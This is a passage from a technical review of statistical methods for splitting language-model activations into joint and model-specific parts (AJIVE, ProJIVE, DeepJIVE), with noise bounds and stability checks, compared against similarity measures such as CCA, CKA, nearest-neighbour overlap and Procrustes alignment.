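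CJIVE also gives a formula for the joint scores of new objects, which here are texts. The formula takes each model's component scores for the new text, applies the weights from the original analysis and averages the results. Researchers could therefore estimate the joint and individual parts on one set of texts and check whether the two models' scores still agree on another set.

In simulations by Murden and colleagues, AJIVE and CJIVE were accurate when given the right number of components per block. When given too many, they were generally inaccurate and tended to find too few joint patterns. Both usually did better than the original algorithm when the joint signal was weak, which supports Zhou and colleagues' objection.

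### ProJIVE and a likelihood

AJIVE gives both models' versions of a pattern equal weight, even if one is much noisier. Murden, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Joint and Individual Variation Explained (ProJIVE) for Data Integration*, instead treat the scores as random variables. The activation of model k on text i is

x_ik = U_k z_i + W_k b_ik + noise,

where z_i contains the joint scores of the text and b_ik its individual scores for that model. All the scores are independent and normally distributed. The method looks for the loadings and noise levels that make the data most likely. It uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. With the current loadings, it computes the expected scores of each text and their uncertainty. With those scores, it fits the loadings again by regression. A model with a clear version of a joint pattern automatically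 has more influence on the joint scores.

The simulations used 1,000 objects, with 20 features in the first block and either 20 or 200 in the second. Every method was given the true ranks. For some of the settings, the table lists the average distance between the true and estimated joint score spaces, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Joint patterns | Features in block 2 | Joint share of variation, blocks 1 and 2 | ProJIVE | AJIVE | Original JIVE |
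|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10% and 10% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 200 | 10% and 50% | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 10% and 10% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 200 | 50% and 50% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

ProJIVE's advantage over AJIVE is largest when one block is much more informative than the other, but AJIVE did better with three weak patterns in two small blocks. Both methods often estimated the joint loadings about equally accurately, so ProJIVE's gain is mainly in the scores. ProJIVE is much slower than AJIVE, and it failed to converge when the second block had 10,000 features.

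The statistical model also changes what counts as joint. It assumes that the individual scores of different language models are uncorrelated, so any correlation between two language models must come from the joint part. Models A and D would then have two joint patterns instead of one.

Murden and colleagues also prove that the data may not determine how much of a model's variation is joint. Suppose each of two models has one joint and one individual pattern, both along the same direction and each with a variance of 1. The data fix the total variance of 2 in each model and the covariance of 1 between them. But a joint variance of 2 in the first model and 0.5 in the second would give the same covariance, because the square root of 2 × 0.5 is also 1. The joint share of the first model's signal could therefore be 50 per cent, 100 per cent or, if the two joint variances are swapped, as low as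 25 per cent. The original JIVE's rank condition excludes this case.

### DeepJIVE and nonlinear maps

*DeepJIVE* (Drexler, Risk and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear maps with neural networks. Each block gets two autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a short code and reconstruct it from the code. One produces the joint code and the other the individual code, and the sum of their outputs should reproduce the input. The joint codes of different blocks can be made to agree in three ways: penalising the differences between them, requiring each block's decoder to work with the other blocks' codes, or merging them into a single code. Another small network is trained to predict the individual code from the joint one, and whatever it can predict is penalised during training. This penalty plays the role of JIVE's orthogonality condition.

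With a single linear layer, DeepJIVE approximately recovered the joint and individual parts of simulated data modelled on the original JIVE example. In another test, each object was a pair of different handwritten images of the same digit. A classifier using only the joint code recognised the digits better when the networks had one or two nonlinear layers than when they were linear. However, the images reconstructed from the joint code alone were often hard to interpret.

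For language models, nonlinear maps carry a further risk. A powerful enough encoder might reconstruct much of the input text from any model's activations, and could then compute almost any property of that text. Because all the models process the same texts, the property would look shared whether or not the models represent it in a usable form. Linear maps limit this risk, which seems a good reason to start with them.

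### The cost for language models

For K models of width d and n texts, with n larger than d, the SVDs in AJIVE's first step take roughly K × n × d² multiplications. If one keeps r components per model, decomposing the stacked patterns takes about n × (Kr)², far fewer. A full SVD of the stacked blocks in the original algorithm takes about n × (Kd)², K times as many as AJIVE's first step, and the algorithm repeats it in every round. Solvers that compute only the strongest components reduce this number considerably.

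For four models of width 2,048, with four million matched windows (the number Ognev and colleagues used) and 50 components per model, the first step needs about 1.7 × 10¹³ multiplications per model, and decomposing the stacked patterns needs 1.6 × 10¹¹ in total. The 1,000 random projections for the noise limit need more, about 8 × 10¹⁴ per model. Running a model with a billion parameters takes about one multiplication per parameter per token, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for four million tokens, so getting the activations takes several times more computation than analysing them.

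Storage may be the bigger problem, since each block would take 33 gigabytes at four bytes per number. One can avoid storing the blocks by running all the models on the same batch of texts and adding up the products of their activations. Four models need only ten tables of these sums, each with at most 2,048 rows and columns. After centring, the tables are enough to compute every loading and principal angle.

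### Block scaling and massive activations

The original algorithm needs some kind of scaling, because the norms of Ognev and colleagues' models differ by a factor of a thousand, so their sums of squares differ by a factor of a million.

Dividing by the Frobenius norm causes a different problem if most of a block's variation comes from a few coordinates. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes "massive activations", exceptionally large values in a few coordinates, as pervasive in language models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in several model families they first appear in a single layer, and the residual stream then carries them to deeper layers. They typically appear early in the network, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*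 (2026), so choosing a middle layer won't avoid them. Changing the architecture may not help either. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a model with a separate, protected channel for its answer. The massive activations reappeared in whichever representation that model decoded from.

Suppose one such coordinate holds 98 per cent of the variation in model P, while model Q has no such coordinate. Language accounts for 30 per cent of the remaining variation in P and 30 per cent of all the variation in Q. After scaling, language contributes 0.006 from P and 0.3 from Q to the stack, while the massive coordinate contributes 0.98. The first joint pattern will therefore be that of the massive coordinate, even though Q lacks it. Even if the algorithm eventually finds the right split, language will explain 0.6 per cent of the variation in P and 30 per cent in Q. The models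 will seem very different, although language accounts for the same share of the variation in both once the massive coordinate is excluded.

If both models have massive activations, they may even share a pattern unrelated to the texts' content. Suppose the first token of every text has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero. Averaging over the tokens gives about 100 for a text of ten tokens and about 25 for a text of forty. The averaged coordinate then measures text length, and any two models with this property will appear to have a strong joint pattern.

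AJIVE is less sensitive to this, because every score pattern kept in step 1 has length one, so a massive coordinate counts as only one pattern among many. But the massive coordinate can still distort step 1 itself. Keeping enough components to explain 95 per cent of the variation would leave model P with only the massive component, so a fixed number of components is safer.

Another option is to scale every coordinate to the same variance, as Murden, Zhang and colleagues did with brain data. This stops the massive coordinates from dominating, but it makes the result depend on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream and inflates coordinates that hardly vary. It seems better to remove the few massive coordinates from each block before scaling and to report the split both with and without them.

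## What a finite set of texts can and cannot determine

For noise-free signals, the lemma of Feng and colleagues guarantees exactly one split into joint and individual parts. It does not guarantee that one can recover this split from noisy data, which depends on the noise, how many components one keeps and how nearly the models' individual patterns agree. The factors within each part are not unique unless one adds assumptions that JIVE does not make.

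### How far noise can turn a score space

Suppose a component has strength 10 and the noise adds a perpendicular pattern of strength 2. The estimated pattern then lies about 11 degrees from the true one. AJIVE's noise limit extends this idea to whole score spaces through Wedin's theorem. If one keeps the correct number of components,

sin θ_k ≤ max(‖E_k V_kᵀ‖, ‖E_kᵀ L_k‖) / s.

Here θ_k is the largest angle between the true and estimated score spaces of model k. V_k contains the kept score patterns as rows, L_k contains their loadings as columns, and s is the smallest singular value kept. The norm ‖·‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

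AJIVE's estimate of the noise from random directions works if the noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction). Feng and colleagues checked the limit on 10,000 simulated copies of a block with 100 features and 100 objects. With the right number of components, the 95 per cent limit covered the true angle in 93.7 per cent of the copies. For a block with 10,000 features and 100 objects, even the 50 per cent limit covered it every time. The limit is far too loose for such a block, so AJIVE may accept patterns that are not joint. Blocks from language models can have many more texts than coordinates, which should reduce the problem because the larger of the two terms then governs the score patterns.

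### Too few or too many components

Feng and colleagues also tried wrong ranks on these two blocks, which share one pattern and have individual patterns 45 degrees apart.

| Components kept, small and large block | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | No joint pattern, because most of it lies in the large block's third component |
| 2 and 3 (correct) | One joint pattern |
| 3 and 3 | AJIVE can no longer rule out the 45-degree pair as a second joint pattern |
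| 2 and 4 | The noise limit is looser than the limit for random directions, so it is useless |

If one keeps too many components, the weakest is noise. Its small singular value becomes the s in Wedin's bound, which loosens the bound.

Sergazinov, Taeb and Gaynanova (2024), in *A spectral method for multi-view subspace learning using the product of projections*, worked out when one can count the joint patterns correctly. For two models, they multiply the projection onto one score space by the projection onto the other. The singular values of the product are the cosines of the principal angles, so without noise they equal 1 for joint patterns and are smaller for individual ones. Noise lowers the joint values by at most ε₁ and raises the others by at most ε₂. If c is the cosine of the smallest angle between the individual score spaces, the count is correct when

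1 − ε₁ > c + ε₂.

If the truncation drops a joint pattern, ε₁ equals 1 and the condition fails. Keeping extra components hardly affects ε₁ but raises ε₂, because random directions can line up by chance. If both score spaces have qn dimensions over n texts, with q below one half, chance alone can produce a cosine of about 2√(q(1 − q)) between them. With 50 components, this cosine is 0.87 (an angle of 30 degrees) for 200 texts and 0.26 (75 degrees) for 3,000 texts.

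Sergazinov and colleagues conclude that slightly too many components are better than too few, but their simulations with 50 objects only partly support this. The scores below measure how well the estimated joint and individual spaces match the true ones, with 10 as a perfect match. The angle is between the individual parts.

| Components kept | AJIVE, 90° | Product method, 90° | AJIVE, 30° | Product method, 30° |
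|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 too few | 8.54 | 8.44 | 7.65 | 7.86 |
| Each method's own choice | 9.81 | 9.91 | 8.55 | 9.75 |
| 1 to 3 too many | 9.17 | 9.19 | 7.70 | 8.01 |

When the individual parts were perpendicular, keeping too many components did less harm than keeping too few. When the parts were 30 degrees apart, the two mistakes harmed AJIVE's results about equally. Language models that process the same texts probably have correlated individual parts, so for them, keeping too many components may not be much safer than keeping too few.

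The product method's large advantage at 30 degrees must come from how it chooses the numbers of patterns, not from the product itself. AJIVE's squared singular values are one plus the cosines that the product method uses, so the two methods return the same joint space when given the same score spaces and the same number of joint patterns. To choose the numbers, the product method simulates new pairs of blocks with the observed angles and strengths, adds noise, and measures how far the cosines fall.

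Choosing the ranks for real data still required human judgement. For 167 colorectal tumours, an automatic rule kept 40 and 42 components in the two blocks, and the cosines showed no clear groups. Sergazinov and colleagues then looked for the point where the singular values level off and kept 16 components in each block, which separated the cosines more clearly. With these ranks, AJIVE found nine joint patterns and the product method found eight. The extra pair that AJIVE treated as joint was 52 degrees apart.

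### When more models help

Additional models provide more copies of each joint pattern to average. *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE* (Yang and Ma, 2025) calculates how much this helps. The result depends on δ, which measures how far the individual patterns are from agreeing. The average of the projections onto the K individual score spaces has a largest eigenvalue of at most 1 − δ. For two models with individual patterns 45 degrees apart, δ is 0.15. If nine of ten models share a pattern, δ is at most 0.1. If all ten share it, δ is zero and the pattern is actually joint.

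Let σ be the typical size of the noise in one entry, s the strength of the weakest signal component in any model, and η = σ√n / s the relative noise. For blocks of similar size and strength with r joint patterns, where r is small, and with low enough noise, the error of AJIVE is at most about

η √(1/K + r/(nKδ)) + η² / (δ · min(1, Kδ)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The error is the sine of the largest angle between the true and the estimated joint space. The left term falls as 1/√K, and Yang and Ma prove that no method can do better than this term. The right term stops falling once K exceeds 1/δ. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the left term falls from 0.05 for four models to 0.02 for 25. The right term is already 0.02, so further models add little. With δ = 0.1, the right term stays at 0.1 however many models one adds.

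The error persists because the SVD of each block is slightly biased, and averaging can't remove a bias that points the same way in every block. In simulations with up to 10,000 blocks, the error stopped falling when all the blocks had the same loadings. Even when Yang and Ma gave an estimator the true joint space for estimating the individual parts, its error did not vanish. They could not prove that every method must fail in this way.

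Much of the bias is avoidable, at least for two blocks. Song, Yang and Ma (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Subspace Intersection*, point out that AJIVE weights all components equally, even though weak ones leak further out of the true score space than strong ones. They reweight the components and subtract the expected leakage. For strong signals and similar ranks, this reduces the right-hand term by a factor of √(n/r). In a simulation where the joint pattern was an equal mixture of a strong and a weak component, AJIVE's error stayed nearly constant as the blocks grew, while the corrected error kept falling. The correction relies on independent Gaussian noise, so it may not transfer to activations. *Spectral Joint Subspace Estimation for Heterogeneous Multi-View Data* (2025) makes a simpler change to AJIVE by giving whole blocks different weights. This could help if one model's score space is much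 noisier than the others.

Yang and Ma make the stronger claim that, when δ is far below η, no test can tell whether two blocks share a pattern or have separate patterns at a small angle. This seems wrong. Their argument assumes that the tester knows the first block's pattern, but it uses only the part of the second block whose scores and loadings are both perpendicular to known directions. The rest of the block is more informative. For example, suppose there are 10,000 texts, a signal of strength 1, η = 0.1 and two patterns 11.5 degrees apart, so that δ = 0.01. The tester can project the second block onto the known loading and remove the known pattern. The remainder has a squared length of about 0.010 if the patterns are identical and 0.048 if they are not, and chance changes these numbers by less than 0.001. The simulation by Song and colleagues also lies in the range where Yang and Ma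 claim no test can work, though the method there assumed in advance that one joint pattern existed.

### What noise means for activations

All these results assume random noise that is independent between blocks, but the "noise" in activations is whatever the truncation discards. One can work out some consequences from the noise model, but not their size in real language models.

If the signal is defined as the r strongest components of a block, the remainder is perpendicular to them in both scores and loadings. Both terms in Wedin's bound are then zero and the score space has not tilted, so any angle between two models' patterns is a real difference on those texts. AJIVE would still report a noise limit above zero, because it samples random directions in which the remainder is not zero.

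Suppose two models each have 2,048 coordinates, the variance of the i-th component is proportional to 1/i, and there are far more texts than coordinates. With 10 components kept, a rough calculation gives an estimated tilt of 11 degrees per model, so patterns up to about 22 degrees apart could count as joint. With 50 components, the tilt is 23 degrees and the limit is about 47. The question patterns of models A and D from the earlier example, which are 45 degrees apart, would be individual in the first analysis and could be joint in the second. For activations, the limit is therefore a tolerance that the analyst sets indirectly by choosing the ranks.

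This spectrum also has no gap to show how many components to keep. Components 50 and 51 differ in strength by only 1 per cent, so a slightly different set of texts could swap them. The strongest components would hardly change, but the weakest one kept might change completely. Lock and colleagues' permutation test for individual ranks, which shuffles each coordinate separately, may not help. In a language model, many weak components reflect real correlations between coordinates, so the test could keep hundreds of them.

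The remainders of two models are probably correlated too. Both models may represent a rare topic weakly, with its component just above the cutoff in one model and just below it in the other. AJIVE would then treat a shared pattern as individual.

Randomness comes from the choice of texts, so the dependence between tokens matters. Ognev and colleagues used four million matched windows from 11,500 passages, or roughly 350 per passage. If the windows were independent, two unrelated patterns would typically have a correlation of about 0.0005. If each pattern has a correlation of 0.5 between windows of the same passage, the typical chance correlation is about nine times larger. For patterns that are constant within a passage, such as its language, it is nearly 19 times larger, as if each passage were a single observation.

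A permutation test that shuffles single windows destroys this dependence. Its simulated correlations are too small, so it will classify unrelated patterns as joint. Shuffling whole passages, cut to equal length, would preserve the dependence. AJIVE's limit for random directions is less sensitive to it. Even with 11,500 observations, 50 components per model reach a cosine of only 0.13 by chance. Dependence would affect this limit more if the windows came from a few hundred documents.

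### Rotations inside the joint space

Suppose one has recovered the joint space perfectly and it has r dimensions. For any r-by-r rotation R,

U_k S = (U_k Rᵀ)(R S),

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The rotated score patterns R S are still perpendicular and have length one, and they give exactly the same J_k in every model. No amount of data can favour one version over another. With 50 joint patterns, there are 1,225 free angles. The individual parts have the same problem.

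Suppose two models both have the language pattern (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and the question pattern (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 over the four texts used earlier. Rotating these patterns by 45 degrees gives (1, 0, 0, −1)/√2 and (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2. The first contrasts the English question with the French statement, and the second the English statement with the French question. The original and rotated pairs fit equally well, so identifying single factors requires an added assumption that picks out particular axes.

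AJIVE orders joint patterns by how strongly they correlate across the models. This determines the axes if the correlations differ. But in a perfectly joint space, every angle between the models' subspaces is zero, so all the patterns tie. With real data, small errors may determine the order, and a pattern with a slightly higher correlation need not be a more natural concept.

**Ordering by variance.** One can instead take the principal components of J_k. Feng and colleagues offer this as an alternative output and note that the resulting patterns can differ completely between blocks, even though they span the same space. *Joint estimation of high-dimensional spiked covariance matrices via a partially shared subspace* (2026) treats the shared directions as principal components of each dataset. This removes the ambiguity if the components have different strengths, but it excludes models that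 mix a shared pattern with an individual one in the same component. Even under this assumption, a strong individual direction that is closely aligned across datasets can be mistaken for a shared one, and a weak shared direction can go undetected in the noise.

**Sparsity.** Murden and colleagues suggest varimax, a rotation that makes a few loadings large and the rest small. For activations, the result would depend on the axes of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary. One could instead look for sparse scores, where each factor is zero on most texts. In the four-text example, this criterion would favor the mixed patterns over language and question, because half of their entries are zero. Sparse scores suit features that are active on few texts, but they can break up a broad distinction.

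A non-negativity constraint requires every score to be zero or positive, so a factor can only be present or absent. Centred patterns always have negative entries, so this constraint rules out centring, and "English versus French" becomes two factors, one for each language. The solution may still not be unique, and making it unique usually requires further conditions, such as a text for each factor on which no other factor is active.

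**Independence.** Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the rotation that makes the factors as statistically independent as possible. Murden and colleagues suggest applying it to the loadings, but one can also apply it to the scores. In the example, ICA would select language and question, since knowing a text's language does not help predict whether it is a question. The mixed patterns are uncorrelated, but they are dependent because one is zero exactly when the other is not. ICA fails if more than one factor has a normal distribution. Whether factors are independent also depends on the collection of texts, and independence is a poor assumption for related concepts such as law and criminal law.

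### Checks on stability

A split-half test repeats the analysis on two random halves of the collection. No document should appear in both halves, because windows from the same passage would make the halves look more alike than they are. Each half gives weights for computing the joint scores from a model's activations. Since the two halves' scores describe different texts, one can apply both sets of weights to a third group of texts and compute the principal angles between the resulting score spaces. Comparing whole spaces makes more sense than comparing single factors, which may have rotated.

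The third group can also test agreement between the models. AJIVE's joint pattern is a compromise of the kind that Smilde and colleagues describe and may lie in neither model's score space, so it is better to compute each model's own version of the pattern on the held-out texts and report the correlation between the two versions. A joint pattern that reflects a chance alignment should lose most of its correlation on these texts. Using texts from a different source makes the test harder to pass and may reveal patterns that depended on the original mixture of texts.

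Running AJIVE with different ranks shows which joint patterns persist. Feng and colleagues did this with death rates of Spanish men and women between 1908 and 2002, using years as the objects. With one component per block, AJIVE found no joint pattern. With two per block it found one, and with three for men and two for women it found two. With four and five components these two remained, and another angle appeared just inside a much looser limit. Feng and colleagues attributed that angle to correlated individual parts. For language models, each model's rank should be varied separately, because the models' spectra may differ greatly.

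Refitting on resampled data gives a rough measure of uncertainty. Song and colleagues did this 2,000 times for gene activity and liver fats in 40 mice, keeping both sets of measurements from each mouse together. Their method and AJIVE captured the genetic difference between the mice about equally well, but the corrected joint scores contained less of the effect of diet, which earlier analyses had found mainly in the fats. For language models, one would resample whole documents and keep all the models' activations on each document together. The resulting intervals should be interpreted cautiously. Agterberg (2026), in *Statistically and Computationally Optimal Estimation and Inference of Common Subspaces*, studied matrices that share one subspace completely and found that inference that adapts to an unknown noise level may be impossible even when the noise is low enough to estimate the subspace.

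One can test the whole procedure by adding a known score pattern to the real activations of every model, along a random direction in each, and lowering its strength until the method no longer finds it. Simulated blocks allow a fuller test because the true joint space is known. Their remainders should imitate real activations, with a gradual spectrum and dependence within documents, since isotropic noise would make the task too easy. Sergazinov and colleagues score such tests by the share of the true space that the estimate recovers and the share of the estimate that lies outside the true space. If the true joint space has two dimensions and the method returns both plus a perpendicular third, these shares are 1 and 1/3. Planting pairs of patterns 10, 20, 30 and 45 degrees apart would show the angle at which the method, with the chosen settings, stops merging two different patterns.

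## How JIVE differs from similarity scores and from rotation into a common space

Most comparisons of neural networks use a simpler method than JIVE, such as a similarity score, which measures how much two models agree as a single number, or an alignment, which maps one model's activations into another's. JIVE instead separates the part of the activations that agrees from the part that doesn't. Without that separation, a score can be hard to interpret. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that more capable language models agree more with vision models, but their score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or major differences that still need an explanation.

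### Three similarity scores

Models A and B from the earlier examples are small enough that we can compute each score by hand. Both represent language. A also separates questions from statements, and B also separates football from cooking.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the two score spaces. Let V_1 and V_2 contain perpendicular score patterns of length one that span each model's score space. The canonical correlations ρ_1, …, ρ_p are the singular values of V_1V_2ᵀ, where p is the dimension of the smaller space. A common summary is their mean square:

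(ρ_1² + … + ρ_p²) / p.

For A and B, the correlations are 1 (language) and 0, so the CCA score, which is their average, is 0.5. These correlations are also the cosines of the principal angles that AJIVE uses, but AJIVE keeps only the patterns whose cosines are close to 1.

A CCA score doesn't change under any invertible linear map of the activations, even one that stretches a single direction a thousandfold. The usual justification is that the next layer's weights could undo any such map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object that the strength of a pattern is informative, because networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large components. CCA can give two networks that match only in their strongest components the same score as two that match only in their weakest.

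They recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. It starts from a table of similarities between texts for each model, X_kᵀX_k, whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the activations on texts i and j. CKA is the cosine between the two models' tables. For centred blocks, it equals

CKA = ‖X_1X_2ᵀ‖² / (‖X_1X_1ᵀ‖ · ‖X_2X_2ᵀ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Kornblith and colleagues also write it in terms of principal components. If s_i and t_j are the strengths of the components in the two models, and c_ij is the correlation between score pattern i of one model and score pattern j of the other, then

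CKA = Σ_i Σ_j s_i² t_j² c_ij² / (√(Σ_i s_i⁴) · √(Σ_j t_j⁴)).

This is the sum used in the CCA score, with each term weighted by the variation that the two patterns explain. A's components have squared strengths of 144 and 36, and B's have 32 and 8. Only language contributes to the numerator, so CKA is 144 × 32 / (148.4 × 33.0) = 0.94. Rotations, reflections and overall scaling don't change CKA, but stretching a single direction can change it.

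Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks of identical design, trained from different starting points. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the corresponding one. CKA matched the layers correctly in 99.3 per cent of cases, compared with 10.6 per cent for the mean squared canonical correlation. When they repeated the test with transformers, all the measures passed and the canonical correlation was among the best, so CKA's large advantage may not carry over to language models.

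The weighting also makes CKA sensitive to extreme values. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared activations of language models from different families on 1,456 words. The average CKA in late layers was 0.76, and it rose to 0.88 when they capped values at the 95th percentile.

Huh and colleagues preferred mutual nearest neighbours because they considered CKA too strict. It may not matter, they argue, exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. For each text i, one finds the set N_1(i) of the m texts whose activations are nearest in the first model, and the corresponding set N_2(i) in the second. The score is the average over all texts of

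|N_1(i) ∩ N_2(i)| / m.

With m = 1, models A and B score 1, because each text's nearest neighbour in both models is the other text in the same language. With m = 2, they score 0.5, because the second neighbours differ. For example, the second neighbour of the English football question is the French question in A and the French football text in B.

This score changes only when the neighbours change. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a nonlinear change of all the distances that keeps their order does not affect neighbour overlap, but can lower CKA. However, neighbour overlap depends on the number of texts. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) keeps m at 10 and increases the collection from 1,024 image-caption pairs to about a million, the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models becomes much weaker. Shi and colleagues attribute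 the fall in overlap at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer. Model depth and width can also affect similarity scores, according to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), so a score needs a suitable baseline.

### Rotating one model onto another

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one model's activations as close as possible to another's:

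minimise ‖Q X_1 − X_2‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q.

A single SVD, X_2X_1ᵀ = P D Tᵀ, gives the solution Q = P Tᵀ. The quality of the fit is the sum of the singular values in D divided by ‖X_1‖ · ‖X_2‖, which is the cosine of the angle between the two blocks after the best rotation. For A and B it is 67.9 / 84.9 = 0.80. An orthogonal map needs two spaces of the same dimension. If the dimensions differ, one can add rows of zeros to the block with fewer rows, as *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) describes, or reduce both blocks to the same number of principal components.

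A rotation preserves all distances and angles within a model's representations. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) chose rotations in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* because a general linear map can reshape one model's representations until they resemble the other's.

Generalised Procrustes analysis extends the method to K models. It looks for one orthogonal matrix per model and a consensus G:

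minimise ‖Q_1X_1 − G‖² + … + ‖Q_KX_K − G‖².

The algorithm alternates between rotating every block towards G and replacing G with the average of the rotated blocks. Translating from model 1 to model 2 means applying model 1's rotation into the common space and then the inverse of model 2's rotation. *Multi-way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) lists three advantages over a separate map for every pair: five models need five maps instead of twenty, a new model needs only one more, and translating through an intermediate model gives the same result as translating directly.

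Rotation into a common space can hardly change how a model's activations cluster, because it preserves the distances that clustering uses. Achara and colleagues ran short user requests through ten multilingual models and clustered each model's activations by the purpose of the request. Agreement with the true categories was 0.198 both before and after the alignment, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

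Generalised CCA allows linear maps other than rotations. In the version that *MOSAIC* (2026) uses for models of medical images, each model has its own linear map W_k, chosen to bring W_kX_k as close as possible to a set of score patterns common to all the models. If those patterns must be perpendicular and of length one, the best set is the one closest to all the score spaces together. AJIVE computes these patterns from the truncated blocks, then uses those that pass its limits to split each block.

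| Comparison | What it ignores, apart from shifts | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map of either model | 0.5 |
| CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.94 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Anything that leaves the neighbours unchanged | 1 with one neighbour, 0.5 with two |
| Procrustes cosine | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.80 |
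| AJIVE's joint patterns | Any invertible linear map, if the truncation keeps the same score spaces | Language |

### Two cases where the methods disagree

The models in the next two pairs all have the same distribution of strengths. Each has 100 perpendicular score patterns, one with strength 10 and 99 with strength 1.

In the "reweighted" pair, both models contain the same 100 patterns, but a different one is strong in each. Pattern 1 might be language and pattern 2 topic. Model 1 represents language with strength 10 and topic with strength 1, and model 2 does the reverse. The score spaces are identical, so every canonical correlation is 1 and JIVE puts everything into the joint parts. CKA is

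(100 × 1 + 1 × 100 + 98) / (100² + 99) = 298 / 10,099 = 0.03.

In the "dominated" pair, the models share only their strongest pattern. Each model's remaining 99 patterns are perpendicular to the other model's remaining 99. CKA is 100² / 10,099 = 0.99, but JIVE finds only one joint pattern and 99 individual ones in each model.

| | Reweighted pair | Dominated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 1 | 0.01 |
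| CKA | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (approximate) | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Joint patterns in JIVE | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Joint share of each model's variation | 100% | 50% |

The neighbour scores are rough estimates for 1,000 texts with normally distributed scores and ten neighbours, where chance would give 0.01. CKA and neighbour overlap rank the two pairs in opposite orders. The Procrustes cosine is nearly the same for both pairs, because a rotation fits badly whether the patterns differ or only their strengths do.

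Differences in strength can arise for trivial reasons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that unequal scaling or duplicated features can make CKA low even when two representations match exactly. In the reweighted pair, model 1 might have 100 copies of a coordinate for language where model 2 has one, which would multiply its strength by 10. But if later layers respond mainly to the largest variation in the residual stream, differences in strength could make the two models behave quite differently, and "everything is joint" would be misleading.

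Real networks can resemble the dominated pair. Kornblith and colleagues found that the CKA similarity between two image networks trained to recognise ten classes came mainly from the largest components. In the last layer before the output, the networks shared a subspace of only about ten of the 64 dimensions, roughly one for each class. If the massive activations described earlier track text length in two language models, the models' CKA will also be high, whatever else they represent.

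JIVE keeps information about strength, because each J_k contains the joint patterns at the strengths they have in model k. One can therefore compute CKA between the joint parts alone. A low value would mean that the models weight their shared patterns differently, whereas a small joint share would mean that they contain different patterns.

### Five language models in one space

Gabriel and colleagues applied generalised Procrustes analysis to the five small models discussed earlier, each with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Qwen2.5, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo are transformers. Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses all earlier input into a fixed-size state instead of attending to earlier tokens directly.

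The 200 inputs covered ten categories, such as questions, statements of fact, emotional text, nonsense and program code. A second set of 200 covered the same categories with new content. For most analyses, the researchers left out code and non-English text, which every model places far from everything else, leaving 160 inputs per set.

They first compared the models without any alignment. At the final layer, the distances between texts in one model had an average rank correlation with those in another of 0.64 on the first set of texts and 0.65 on the second. Shuffling the texts gave correlations around zero. The nearest neighbour of a text was the same in two models for 32 per cent of texts in the first set and 41 per cent in the second, compared with less than 1 per cent by chance. The four pairs of models that included Mamba had the weakest agreement in both sets.

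To build the common space, Gabriel and colleagues reduced each model's representations to 100 principal components and rotated the results towards a consensus. They tested retrieval by taking one model's representation of a held-out text in this space and checking whether the nearest representation from another model belonged to the same text. Each test had 32 candidates, so chance accuracy was 0.03. For comparison, they fitted a separate unrestricted linear map for every ordered pair of models.

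| Layer | Rotation into a common space | Separate linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer, first set | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Final layer, second set | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 25 to 75 per cent of depth, first set | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.56 to 0.67 |

At the final layer, the rotation did better than the less restricted linear map. A linear map between two models with 2,048 coordinates has about 4 million free parameters, and each training set had only 128 texts, so overfitting is a likely explanation. In the middle layers, the linear map did better. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that rotations help only where the models have already converged. The middle layers could also be a milder case of the reweighted pair, with common patterns at very different strengths, which a linear map can correct for but a rotation cannot. AJIVE would help to separate these explanations because it ignores a pattern's strength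 once the truncation has kept the pattern.

Murphy and Brostow found that rotations worked better between other language models. For each word, they computed the direction in activation space that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between two models on the directions for 6,000 words and used it to translate the directions for 300 others. Adding the translated directions to the second model's activations had 92 per cent of the effect of adding directions translated by an unrestricted linear map. But these directions describe how activations influence the output, so the result may not hold for the activations themselves.

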